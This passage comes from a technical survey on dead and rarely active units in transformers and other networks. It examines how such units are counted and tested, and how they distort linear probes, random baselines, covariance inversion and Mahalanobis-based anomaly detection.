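| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 14% | 3% | 24% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 20% | 6% | 56% | Over 99.9% |

On CIFAR-100, more than half the layer's units are dead for a typical class, but 4,095 of the 4,096 units are dead for some classes and live for others. At most about one unit is dead on the whole dataset. The per-class figure is high partly because each class has few images. By the 3/N rule, a unit that never fires on 500 images could still fire on up to 1 in 167 images, compared with 1 in 1,667 for a unit that never fires on 5,000.

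A researcher who studies a network on one class of images, or one kind of prompt, can find many silent units even if the network has no dead units in the usual sense. Token position matters too. Voita and colleagues found units that fired only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. A researcher who left those positions out of the sample would count all of these units as dead.

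### Attention heads

An attention block contains several heads, and each head's output is a weighted average of vectors from different tokens. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored every head on each input in 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models. They then set the outputs of the lowest-scoring heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could zero out 12.2% of heads (range 5.8% to 20.6%) while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

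The count again depended on the rule. Earlier researchers had looked for heads that place most of their attention on the first token, which often carries little meaning, and that rule identified only 4.6% of heads on average. In 8 of the 14 models, the best rule divided the average length of a head's output by the average for its layer, the same form as the dormancy score for units. Its selections also varied less between tests. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each rule to pick out 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model, the attention rule selected mostly heads in late layers on MMLU but many in early layers on a test of physical common sense. The output rule selected similar shares of each layer on both.

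However, not all the heads counted in the 12.2% were silent. Picking out 15% of heads in that OLMo-2 model required a cut-off of about 0.45, so some of the selected heads had outputs almost half as large as the layer's average. The selection also changed with every input, so the result doesn't justify permanently deleting 12.2% of the heads. And because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best rule for each model on the same test they report, the average is somewhat inflated.

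Fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B illustrates the difference between inactive and dispensable heads. The share of heads that the model could lose rose from 8.3% to 19.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, but the distribution of head scores barely changed. The model apparently tolerated the loss of heads better on this test, although its heads were about as active as before.

### Experts that shrink together

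All the routed experts in a layer can become inactive without any sign in the usual training measurements. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 60 billion parameters and 768 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. The router sent each token to eight of these, in addition to one shared expert that processed every token. In the lower layers, the routed experts' weights grew at first, then shrank to less than a tenth of their starting size. Training and validation loss kept falling normally, and the router's load-balancing measurements looked healthy. When Jin and colleagues switched off every routed expert in an affected layer, the model's quality hardly changed.

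This result is plausible because an expert's output in this model depends on the product of its gate, up and output weights. If each shrinks to a tenth of its original size, the output becomes roughly a thousand times smaller.

Relative rules can miss this kind of failure. If all the experts in a layer shrink by the same factor, each unit's output remains typical for its layer, so its dormancy score stays near 1. The same problem would arise in a block like the last one in ViT-L/16 if its units had tiny outputs of similar size. Finding such a layer requires either a deletion test or an absolute measure, such as how much the block adds to the residual stream.

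Normal-sized weights do not show that an expert is useful either. Jin and colleagues traced much of the shrinkage to epsilon, a small constant in AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay). Gradients in the lower layers were so small that epsilon held back the updates while weight decay kept shrinking the weights. Lowering epsilon or switching to Muon prevented the visible collapse, but downstream performance did not improve accordingly. The absence of dead units in Laguna's experts is therefore only limited evidence that those experts are useful.

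A different remedy did improve performance. In a model with 180 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues made an early mixture-of-experts layer predict the next token directly for the first 4,000 of 135,000 training steps. The experts no longer collapsed, and the model's MMLU score rose by 2.8 points. The collapsed layers therefore contained capacity that the model could have used.

Jin and colleagues made their 60-billion-parameter model sparser, narrower and deeper than usual to expose the problem, so its rate of collapse is not typical. But they also report collapsed layers in three released models: MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. In another released model, Kimi-K3, a correction that spreads tokens evenly among experts overrides the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens in some layers. An expert can therefore receive its share of tokens even when the router would not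 have chosen it.

### Which models and layers to suspect

In language models, the MLP layers nearest the input are the most likely to contain dead units. OPT, Phi-2, Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2 all show this pattern despite their different activation functions. The pattern doesn't depend on the Muon optimizer, since OPT dates from 2022 and Muon from 2024.

Training with Muon is still a reason to check for inactive units. Dewulf and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 as large models trained with it, and they note that mixture-of-experts models often begin with an ordinary MLP layer like the one in Laguna. In very sparse mixtures, it is also worth running a deletion test on the lower expert layers. In vision transformers, the final layers are worth checking, because the clearest case there is a last block.

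Later MLP layers in language models are a safer choice, as are the dense Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models. Newer models in the same family are not necessarily as safe. Qwen2.5 had almost no dead units in the blocks that Singh and Sajjad tested, but Qwen3.5 is among the models with collapsed layers.

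## Does a unit that looks inactive do nothing?

A unit with a low average output may never fire, or it may fire strongly but only on rare inputs. Its outputs may be small or negative and still carry information that later layers use. It may also change the network's predictions by an indirect route that standard measurements leave out. Without further testing, we can conclude that a unit does nothing only if its output is exactly zero on every input in the sample, and the conclusion covers only those inputs.

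### Silent units and rarely active ones

Deleting a unit that outputs exactly zero on every input changes nothing on those inputs, however large its outgoing weights are.

Whether a rarely active unit looks inactive can depend on how its output is averaged. If a unit outputs a on a share r of inputs and zero otherwise, its mean absolute output is ra and its root-mean-square output is a√r, which is ten times larger at r = 1%. Unit C from the made-up layer of four outputs 5 on 10 of 1,000 inputs and counts as dormant at τ = 0.1. Its root-mean-square output is 0.5, about a third of the layer's median and well above the 5% cut-off that Dewulf and colleagues used for Rnj-1. Their rule is therefore less likely than one based on mean absolute output to discard units that fire rarely but strongly, although a unit that fired equally strongly on only one input in 100,000 would still fall below the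 cut-off.

Deletion tests can also miss units that rarely fire. If a unit fires on one token in 10,000, and deleting it raises the model's loss on those tokens by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.0001, which most experimenters would treat as no change. A fair test has to measure the increase in loss on the inputs where the unit fires. For the units in OPT that respond to a single token, those inputs are texts containing that token.

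### Small and negative outputs

Interpretability researchers often describe a unit by the inputs that give it the largest positive outputs. This works for ReLU, which has no negative outputs, but GELU and SiLU can also output small negative values.

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use those values. In three models with SiLU gates, they standardised each unit's gate sums (the inputs to SiLU) and measured how far their distribution was from a normal curve. They then selected the 1% of units in each layer that were furthest from it. Such units tend to produce very different sums for very similar inputs.

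The intervention set every negative gate sum in the selected units to zero and left positive sums unchanged. Since SiLU(0) = 0, the units output zero wherever their gate had been negative. One control did the same to a random 1% of units. A second control did so to the units whose distributions were closest to normal, adding units until the model predicted ordinary text about as badly as under the main intervention. The table gives accuracy on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, which tests whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

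| Model | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Random 1% | Matched control (share of units changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% (40%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% (50%) |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% (20%) |

Llama and Mistral dropped almost to chance, while the matched controls stayed within three points of the unchanged models. The selected units mattered less on BLiMP, a broader grammar test, where scores dropped by 1.9 to 5.4 points.

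The matched control mainly harmed abilities other than grammar. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, it raised Llama's error by about 11 points on average, compared with about 4 for the selected units. The negative outputs of ordinary units therefore matter too, at least when many of them are removed together. The split between grammar and other abilities is less clear in Qwen, where changing the selected units did more harm than the matched control on four of the eight tests.

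A further experiment made the negative outputs positive without changing their size. Doing this to the 2% of units with the most unusual distributions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.5 to 2,277. This is strong evidence that later layers depend on these outputs being negative.

However, the selected units also had positive outputs, so they were not inactive in the usual sense. Zeroing the positive outputs did more damage than zeroing the negative ones. The experiments show that small negative values can carry information, but not that a unit with only such values would be important. Kong and colleagues also found that zeroing negative sums does the most damage in layers where these units separate similar inputs by giving both of them negative sums. They treat this as only suggestive, because the zeroing erases that kind of separation.

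The sign of a SwiGLU unit's output depends on two sums, the gate sum and the up sum. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for examining such units, distinguishes the four combinations of positive and negative sums, which sometimes have quite different functions. When both sums are negative, the output is positive but relatively weak. With a gate sum of −1 and an up sum of −2, it is about 0.54, compared with 1.46 when both signs are reversed. A cut-off based on strength will therefore tend to remove these "double-negative" activations first.

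In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert unit activations on each forward pass of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This raised the loss by only 2.9%. But they also report that restoring double-negative activations recovered reasoning, which suggests that a particular ability can be damaged even when average loss rises only slightly.

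The weakest units differ from token to token, so the 92.2% figure doesn't mean that 92.2% of units are dispensable. The figure also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their units on each token, compared with 7.8% of the expert units in Goodfire's test.

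Negative outputs can also be large. If a SwiGLU unit's gate is open and its up sum is strongly negative, the unit adds the reverse of its output vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" through negative activations in two unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the unit activates does not mention John. A rule that calls a unit dead if its output never rises above some positive value could discard a unit like this one.

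### Effects through normalisation

Some units strongly affect a model's confidence but have little direct effect on which token it predicts. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the model's output, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

At the end of a transformer, LayerNorm divides the residual stream vector x by its standard deviation s(x). The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the result into logits, one score per possible next token. Suppose a unit with activation h and output vector w adds hw to the residual stream. Leaving out LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned constants,

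logits = W_U(x + hw) ÷ s(x + hw)

An entropy neuron's output vector w lies almost entirely in directions that W_U maps to nearly zero, so W_U·w is small and the numerator barely changes. But hw still makes the vector longer, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the logits together. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the logits keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the model much less confident, with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

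In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 residual stream directions have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. Earlier researchers had noticed that these neurons have unusually long output vectors. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they served no purpose.

To measure the indirect route, they fixed a unit's activation at its average and recorded the change in loss, which is the total effect. They then repeated this with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The total and direct effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen units. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and for some the direct effect was only a small fraction of it.

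Entropy neurons can look idle in direct logit attribution even when their activations are not low. This common method multiplies a unit's output vector by the unembedding matrix W_U and ignores the change in the normalization divisor. Counts based on activation can also miss the effect of units with long output vectors. A unit with a tenth of another's activation adds an equally large vector to the residual stream if its output vector is ten times as long.

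*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined entropy neurons when the prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training. It found that in Llama-3-8B these neurons have shorter output vectors than other units, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2. A long output vector is therefore not a reliable way to identify entropy neurons.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for entropy neurons only among the quarter of units with the longest output vectors. It found largely the same neurons before and after post-training, and concluded that they can't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. But the search could have missed units like those in Llama-3-8B.

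Removing LayerNorm should disable the indirect route. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared versions of GPT-2 Medium with and without it. In the original model, deleting the three strongest entropy neurons, which regulate confidence, changed entropy far more than loss, as Stolfo and colleagues' account predicts. But the disabled neurons did not fully explain why the versions without LayerNorm were overconfident. Even when deletion made the models' entropies equal, their losses still differed by about 2%. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also treats entropy neurons as adjusting confidence at the output, not as computing it in the first place.

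### The silencing test

Norton tested whether a count of live units identifies the ones that matter. The method was to set the outputs of some units in a trained game-playing agent to zero and let it play again. If the count identifies the right units, silencing those counted as live should reduce the score to a low level chosen in advance, and silencing those counted as dead should leave it about the same.

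Zeroing a unit that was already at exactly zero on every input in the sample changes nothing on those inputs. The test is useful here because Norton's counting rules allow a "dead" unit some activity. Under the main rule, a unit can fire on just under 1% of screens and still count as dead, and those screens might include moments that decide the game.

The agents passed the test in the first Breakout experiments and only just passed in Space Invaders. They failed in three experiments: one offset level of a follow-up on Breakout, an older experiment with a trained encoder, and an experiment that varied the layer's width. Norton did not run the test in several others, including those on Pong. In the Pong agents, the number of live units rose from 3–6 out of 64 on unaltered screens to 59–63 on screens with the average subtracted. The change in activity is real, but without the test we don't know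 whether the agents relied on all the additional units.

Breakout agents trained with a reduced learning rate kept more units alive but scored lower. The smaller learning rate may have slowed learning, so this doesn't show that the extra units were useless.

Silencing both groups is still better than relying on the count alone, but Kong and colleagues' experiments suggest two improvements. One is to silence a random group of the same size for comparison, since deleting enough units of any kind will eventually harm performance. The other is to test the specific behaviour under study. Their main intervention and matched control had similar effects on perplexity, but Llama's grammar score was 55% under one and 86% under the other.

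The test's result also depends on what replaces the unit's output. A GELU unit that always outputs −0.05 carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero slightly shifts the next layer's inputs, and a thousand such shifts could add up. Fixing each unit at its average output, as Stolfo and colleagues did, avoids this shift and removes only the unit's variation. LayerNorm must be recomputed after the replacement, or the test will miss indirect effects.

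### When to leave a unit out

Dropping a unit from an analysis is justified if it outputs exactly zero on all the data being analysed. If its output is only near zero, more evidence is needed. It is good evidence if fixing all the near-silent units at their averages together leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged, including on the inputs where those units are most active.

Small gradients or updates are weaker grounds for treating a unit as inactive. In Rnj-1's later layers, some units would have received only tiny updates from Muon yet had large activations, so a researcher who dropped every such unit would discard some of the layer's strongest signals. The units that Dewulf and colleagues counted as dead are better candidates for removal, because their activations were also low on all four datasets. But they could still contribute a little on every dataset, and Dewulf and colleagues describe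 their survey of released models as preliminary.

If deleting a unit leaves the tested behaviour unchanged, that shows only that the network doesn't need the unit for that behaviour. The unit's output may still vary with the input, and a probe can detect that variation whether or not the network uses it.

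## How do inactive units affect a fitted probe?

A unit that is silent on all of a probe's training data has no effect on the probe's predictions for that data. Units that fire on only a few examples are a bigger problem, because some fitting methods give them very large weights. Dead units also distort comparisons, such as those between selected and random units. No published experiment appears to have removed the dead units from a layer, refitted the same probe and compared the results, so the effects on probe weights are derived from algebra rather than measured.

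### A column of zeros

A linear probe gives each example a score,

s = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d

where hⱼ is the output of unit j. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Logistic regression, a common way to fit the weights, turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for the first class. With y = 1 for examples of that class and y = 0 for the rest, the gradient for weight j is the average over the examples of

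(p − y) × hⱼ

If unit j is dead on the training data, every term is zero and the fit is equally good whatever value wⱼ takes, so the fitting method determines the weight. A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This penalty is the only part of the loss that depends on wⱼ, so the loss is lowest when wⱼ is zero. Gradient descent without a penalty never changes wⱼ, so the weight keeps its random starting value.

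A penalty helps only if training runs long enough. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 0.999998, so 98% of the starting value remains after 10,000 steps.

A leftover random weight matters only if its unit fires on new data, which can easily happen when the training data are narrow. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that units inactive on one example of a task often became active on others, and only a small proportion stayed inactive throughout. The size of the effect depends on the scale of the starting weights. A common scheme draws them uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d. In a layer of 4,096 units, the limit is about 0.016, so a previously inactive unit that outputs 5 shifts the score by at most 0.08. If 1,000 such units fired together, the typical shift would be about 1.4. Starting all the weights at zero avoids the problem.

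A GELU unit that always outputs −0.05 is almost as harmless. Its constant column duplicates the probe's bias, so a ridge penalty that excludes the bias will again push the unit's weight to zero.

### Units that fire a few times

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another way to fit a linear probe, shows why a tiny variance is worse than none. LDA assumes that both classes have the same covariance matrix. If the units are also uncorrelated, the weight for unit j is

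wⱼ = δⱼ ÷ σⱼ²

where δⱼ is the difference between the unit's average outputs on the two classes, and σⱼ² is its variance within a class. A dead unit gives 0 ÷ 0, which at least makes the problem visible.

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 tokens of each class, and one unit outputs 0.01 on three tokens of the first class and zero on everything else. Its mean output differs between the classes by 3 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000003. Its variance is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the first class and zero in the second, for an average of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing the mean difference by this average variance gives a weight of 200, so each firing moves the score by 2. An ordinary unit with a mean difference of 0.1 and a variance of 1 gets a weight of 0.1, so its output would have to change by 20 standard deviations to move the score as much.

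The strength of the output cancels out. If a rare unit fires equally strongly on m tokens of the first class and n of the second, one firing moves the score by about

2(m − n) ÷ (m + n)

A unit that fires on 300 tokens of one class and 200 of the other gives strong evidence of a real difference, but each firing moves the score by only 0.4. A unit that fires only three times gives weak evidence, because all three firings will fall in the same class a quarter of the time even if the unit is unrelated to the label.

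One such unit hardly matters, since it affects about three tokens in 20,000, but many together can obscure the signal. If 100 independent units like the ordinary one carry the signal, the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example of the first class above a random example of the second, is about 0.76. Adding 10,000 unrelated units that each fired on three training tokens lowers the AUROC to about 0.66, because an average of 1.5 of them fire on each new token and each pushes the score in an arbitrary direction.

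Probes do sometimes use enough units for this to happen. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a single probe to all 348,160 MLP units of Gemma 3 4B without filtering out low-variance ones. However, the probe's L1 penalty sets most weights to zero, which would limit the damage.

Logistic regression has a related weakness when a unit fires in only one class. Raising that unit's weight always improves the fit, so without a penalty the best weight is infinite. In this example the gradient starts below one millionth, so gradient descent raises the weight very slowly, and stopping early can hide the problem.

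### Shrinkage helps until the units are standardised

In its simplest form, shrinkage adds a constant to every variance before LDA divides by it. The table shows how much a constant of 0.01 changes the score. The last column is for a unit that fires on the same three tokens but outputs 5 each time.

| Fitting method | Ordinary unit, moved by one standard deviation | Rare unit with output 0.01, one firing | Rare unit with output 5, one firing |
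|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.099 | 0.000003 | 0.55 |
| Standardise, then LDA with shrinkage | 0.099 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Shrinkage almost removes the weak unit because 0.01 is far larger than that unit's variance. It is less effective on the strong unit because it penalises small variance rather than rarity itself.

Standardising brings the problem back. scikit-learn's *StandardScaler* subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The weak unit's standard deviation is about 0.00012, so a single firing becomes a value of about 82. Every rescaled unit now has a variance of 1, so adding 0.01 makes almost no difference. StandardScaler doesn't rescale fully dead units, because it leaves columns that are constant to within rounding error at their original scale, but three firings at 0.01 are enough for a unit to be rescaled.

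The closest experimental evidence comes from probes for hallucinations, plausible but false statements by a language model. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested several probes on three models with around 7 billion parameters. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty reached an average AUROC of 0.952, and LDA with shrinkage reached 0.920. After they whitened the activations, which gives every direction the same variance, logistic regression dropped to 0.790. They attribute the drop to noise in low-variance directions, which whitening amplifies.

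That result supports the mechanism but isn't evidence that dead units are involved. Lee and colleagues probed coordinates of the residual stream, which don't pass through an activation function, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be zero. They also standardised each coordinate for every method, and the ridge probe still did well. Standardising is therefore not harmful in itself, but it is risky in MLP layers with many rarely active units.

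### A misleading direction

A probe can classify well and still point in a misleading direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) explains that a direction learned on standardised activations must be converted back to the original scale before a researcher uses it to intervene on the network. The conversion divides each weight by its unit's standard deviation. In the example, the weak unit's weight rises from 0.024 to about 198, while the ordinary unit's stays near 0.1.

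The converted direction points almost entirely along the rare unit. A researcher might delete that direction from the activations to test whether the network uses it. On most tokens the rare unit is zero, so the deletion removes almost nothing, and the ordinary unit keeps over 99.9999% of its value. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the information the probe found.

Accuracy would probably not reveal a bad probe weight. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes on trained checkpoints had a median accuracy of at least 0.998, which leaves few errors that could point to one.

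A simpler probe uses the difference between the class averages as its weights. If nobody has standardised the activations, the weak unit gets a weight of 0.000003 and has almost no effect on the probe. stefanhex explains in *stefanhex's shortform* that this method can also recover a purer feature direction than logistic regression, which tilts its direction to cancel out other variation and is the better classifier as a result. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the mean difference alone had an AUROC of 0.834.

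### Screening units before fitting

Statisticians have standard checks for nearly constant inputs. *Pre-Processing*, a guide to preparing data for models, warns that such an input may give a few samples undue influence, or may become constant when the data are split for cross-validation. It suggests calculating the ratio of the most common value's frequency to the second most common's, and the number of distinct values as a percentage of the number of samples. For the weak unit, the ratio is 19,997 ÷ 3, or about 6,700, and the percentage is 0.01%, so both would flag it.

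These measures work for ReLU but not for GELU or SwiGLU. A nearly silent GELU unit produces slightly different outputs on almost every token, so the first measure would be near 1 and the second near 100%. For these units, a variance threshold or a count of outputs above a small cut-off is more useful. *nearZeroVar* (Kuhn and Engelhardt) also documents a check for inputs whose distribution is empty in one of the classes, as happens in the worked example.

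Another option is to require a minimum number of firings. *BehaviorBox* (2025) ignores SAE latents with fewer than 10 non-zero activations. If a unit is unrelated to the label and the classes are the same size, the chance that all its firings fall in one class is 1 in 4 for three firings and 1 in 512 for ten. *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses a stricter rule, partly to exclude sporadic activations: it keeps only units that are among the most salient on a set share of examples. Such rules would also discard units that respond reliably to one rare token, which is a mistake if the label concerns that token.

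In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most k MLP units, looking for over 100 features in seven language models. To save computation, they first kept only the units whose average outputs differed most between the classes. As a side effect, this filter drops dead units, whose difference is exactly zero. A unit that fires weakly and rarely has a difference barely above zero.

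The filter does not seem to reduce accuracy much. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) chose the single best unit both with the filter and by testing every unit. For MLP units, the two methods had the same average scores to two decimal places, 0.79 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.82 in an 8-billion-parameter one. But the filter tends to select units with large outputs, so it could miss the small negative signals that Kong and colleagues found to matter for grammar.

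Another common method, ranking units by the size of their weights in a full probe, has the opposite bias. Without a penalty on large weights, a unit with tiny outputs needs a large weight to have any effect, so it can rank at the top. Some dead units may also outrank useful ones if gradient descent has left their weights at random starting values.

### Random units as a baseline

Researchers often show that selected units are special by comparing them with the same number of random ones. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an L1 penalty to select MLP units that predict whether a model's answer is a hallucination. In Mistral-7B, a classifier using these units was 78.4% accurate on trivia questions, compared with 61.7% for one using random units.

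Dead units make a baseline of randomly chosen units too easy to beat. In Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues selected about 0.01% of the units, or roughly 35. If 70% of the pool were dead, as in some layers of OPT-66B, 35 random units would include only about 10 live ones, so the classifier built on the selected units would be compared with a much smaller one. Dead units are unlikely to explain the 17-point gap in Mistral, because Singh and Sajjad found almost none in the three blocks of Mistral-7B that they tested. Drawing the random units only from live ones, ideally with firing rates similar to those of the selected units, would show whether dead units account for any of the gap.

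Deletion experiments have the same weakness. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off 20 selected units per layer cut average performance by 23.5%, while switching off 20 random ones had a negligible effect. Deleting any dead units among the random ones would have had no effect. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) used stricter controls, including random units from each type of weight matrix and units with large weights. Deleting the large-weight units hurt performance, though less than deleting the selected ones. But a unit with large weights can still be dead, so matching controls on weights does not replace matching them on activity.

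Randomly chosen units can do surprisingly well in a probe when they are live. In Lee and colleagues' study, 100 random residual-stream coordinates gave an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.919 for 100 selected ones. If half the coordinates had been dead, the random set would have contained only about 50 live ones, and the selected set's advantage would probably have looked larger.

### Fractions of a layer

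When a paper claims that a small percentage of units is enough, the percentage depends on whether the total includes dead units. If a fraction f of the units is dead, k selected units out of d make up k ÷ (d(1 − f)) of the live ones. Lee and colleagues found that 200 coordinates, or 5.6% of the total in one model, gave an AUROC of 0.933, close to the 0.950 from using all coordinates. In a layer with 70% dead units, the same 5.6% would be almost 19% of the live units. In Rnj-1, where 1.1% of units are dead, the correction would be negligible. Gao and colleagues' claim that fewer than 0.1% of units suffice would still hold after a large correction, since 0.01% would become only 0.03% if 70% of units were dead.

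The definition of "neuron" can change the total even more. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) notes that some researchers use the word for any coordinate of a hidden representation, and others only for MLP units. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 residual-stream coordinates but 14,336 MLP units per layer. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) recommends recording the number and share of inactive units and leaving them out of pairwise comparisons. Stating this share and the unit type would make percentages easier to compare.

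Dead units can also inflate the total used in a statistical test. Cavus and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' selection on different question sets for Gemma 3 4B, and four units appeared in both the trivia and biomedical selections. They calculated that random selection from all 348,160 units would produce such an overlap with a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. If 90% of the units were dead, the probability would be about 10,000 times larger, because it grows roughly as the fourth power of the reduction in the pool, but it would still be tiny. In another comparison, sets of ten and four units shared only one. That overlap would stop being significant at the 5% level if only about 800 units were realistic candidates for selection.

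The selected units also varied between fits. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on resampled data, two selections shared on average between 45% and 69% of the units found in either one. Only 4 of Lee and colleagues' top 20 coordinates were the same in all five folds of the data. Fully dead units can't explain this, because an L1 penalty gives them a weight of zero every time. Cavus and colleagues point to correlated units, which a probe can use interchangeably. Of the 22 units they examined, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected unit. Rarely active units could add to this variation. A standard bootstrap resample misses any particular example 37% of the time, so a unit that fired on only one example would often be inactive throughout the resample. Neither group reported how many units were inactive, so the contribution of rarely active units is unknown.

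### Averages over units

Oikarinen and Weng measured how dead units affect average scores in vision transformers. They described each unit as a weighted list of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", then used a separate image model to predict the unit's activations from that description. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They report that excluding dead units raised most average scores by around 5%, roughly the share of units removed.

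With the best method, excluding the 5.3% of units counted as dead raised the average for ViT-B/16 from 0.349 to 0.363. If those units had all scored zero, the average would have risen to 0.368. The smaller increase implies they scored about 0.1 on average, so their outputs still seem to have varied with image content.

The correction matters more when comparing models. ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, had no dead units in the layer tested and scored 0.377. Excluding dead units cuts its lead over ViT-B/16 from 0.028 to 0.014, so they accounted for about half of the apparent difference in how well the method explained the two models' units.

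## How do inactive units affect covariance, dimension and similarity measures?

A dead unit does not affect measures that only add up entries of the covariance matrix, but it breaks measures that invert it. Nearly dead units are harder to notice because the inverse exists, but they can dominate it, and standardising gives them as much weight as any other unit. Most of this follows from algebra. The experiments described below concern directions with unusually low or high variance, and none of them isolates dead units.

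### A row and column of zeros

The covariance of units j and k is

Cⱼₖ = average over examples of (hⱼ − mⱼ)(hₖ − mₖ)

where mⱼ is unit j's mean output. If unit j is dead, hⱼ and mⱼ are both zero, so row j and column j of the matrix contain only zeros. A GELU unit stuck at −0.05 has the same effect, because subtracting its mean leaves zero.

A dead unit gives the covariance matrix a row of zeros, so the matrix has no inverse. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of these directions. Inverting the matrix replaces every eigenvalue λ with 1/λ. A dead unit's eigenvalue is 0, so the calculation fails. A nearly dead unit with a variance of one millionth gets a value of one million, and no error message appears.

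Too few examples also produce zero eigenvalues. After mean-centring, N examples give at most N − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so a layer of 4,096 units needs at least 4,097 examples before all of its eigenvalues can be non-zero. Collecting more data fixes this shortage, but it doesn't remove the zero eigenvalue caused by a unit that never fires.

Whitening multiplies each direction by 1/√λ, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance in that direction, so it stretches low-variance directions the most. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tracked the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest in a method that edits a model repeatedly and whitens vectors with about 4,096 dimensions, using 100 new vectors per step. The ratio was highest early on, when the method also did worse in some settings. The paper suggests excessive stretching only as a possible cause.

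### Three repairs that give different answers

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an activation vector is, given the variation in a reference sample. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) describes it as the standard way to detect anomalous inputs to trained classifiers. If the units are uncorrelated, the squared distance is

D² = Σ (hⱼ − mⱼ)² ÷ σⱼ²

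where σⱼ² is the variance of unit j. Linear discriminant analysis also divides by variances, so it needs the same repairs.

A pseudo-inverse inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros as they are. Shrinkage, as with probes, adds a constant ε to every variance. The third option is to drop inactive units before any calculation. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated live units with a variance of 1, and another unit outputs 0.5 on a new input. The table shows how much that unit adds to D². In the last column, the unit had fired at 0.5 on four reference tokens in a million, which gives it a variance of one millionth.

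| Repair | Unit was dead in the reference sample | Unit had a variance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| None | No result | 250,000 |
| Pseudo-inverse in double precision | 0 | 250,000 |
| Pseudo-inverse in single precision | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage with ε = 0.01 | 25 | 25 |
| Dropping units with variance below 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

The two pseudo-inverse rows differ because they use different cut-offs for treating eigenvalues as zero. A common default cut-off is the largest eigenvalue times the width of the matrix times the precision of the arithmetic. With 4,096 units, this is about 0.0005 in single precision and 10⁻¹² in double precision. An eigenvalue of one millionth lies between these cut-offs, so it counts as zero only in single precision, and changing the number format changes the answer by 250,000.

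The live units give an ordinary input a D² of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45 if their outputs are normally distributed. An extra 25 would therefore go unnoticed, but an extra 250,000 would hide everything else. If 3,096 units each fired independently on four tokens in a million, about 1.2% of ordinary tokens would activate at least one of them. A detector designed to flag 1% of ordinary tokens would then need a threshold above 250,000, and would miss almost every other kind of anomaly.

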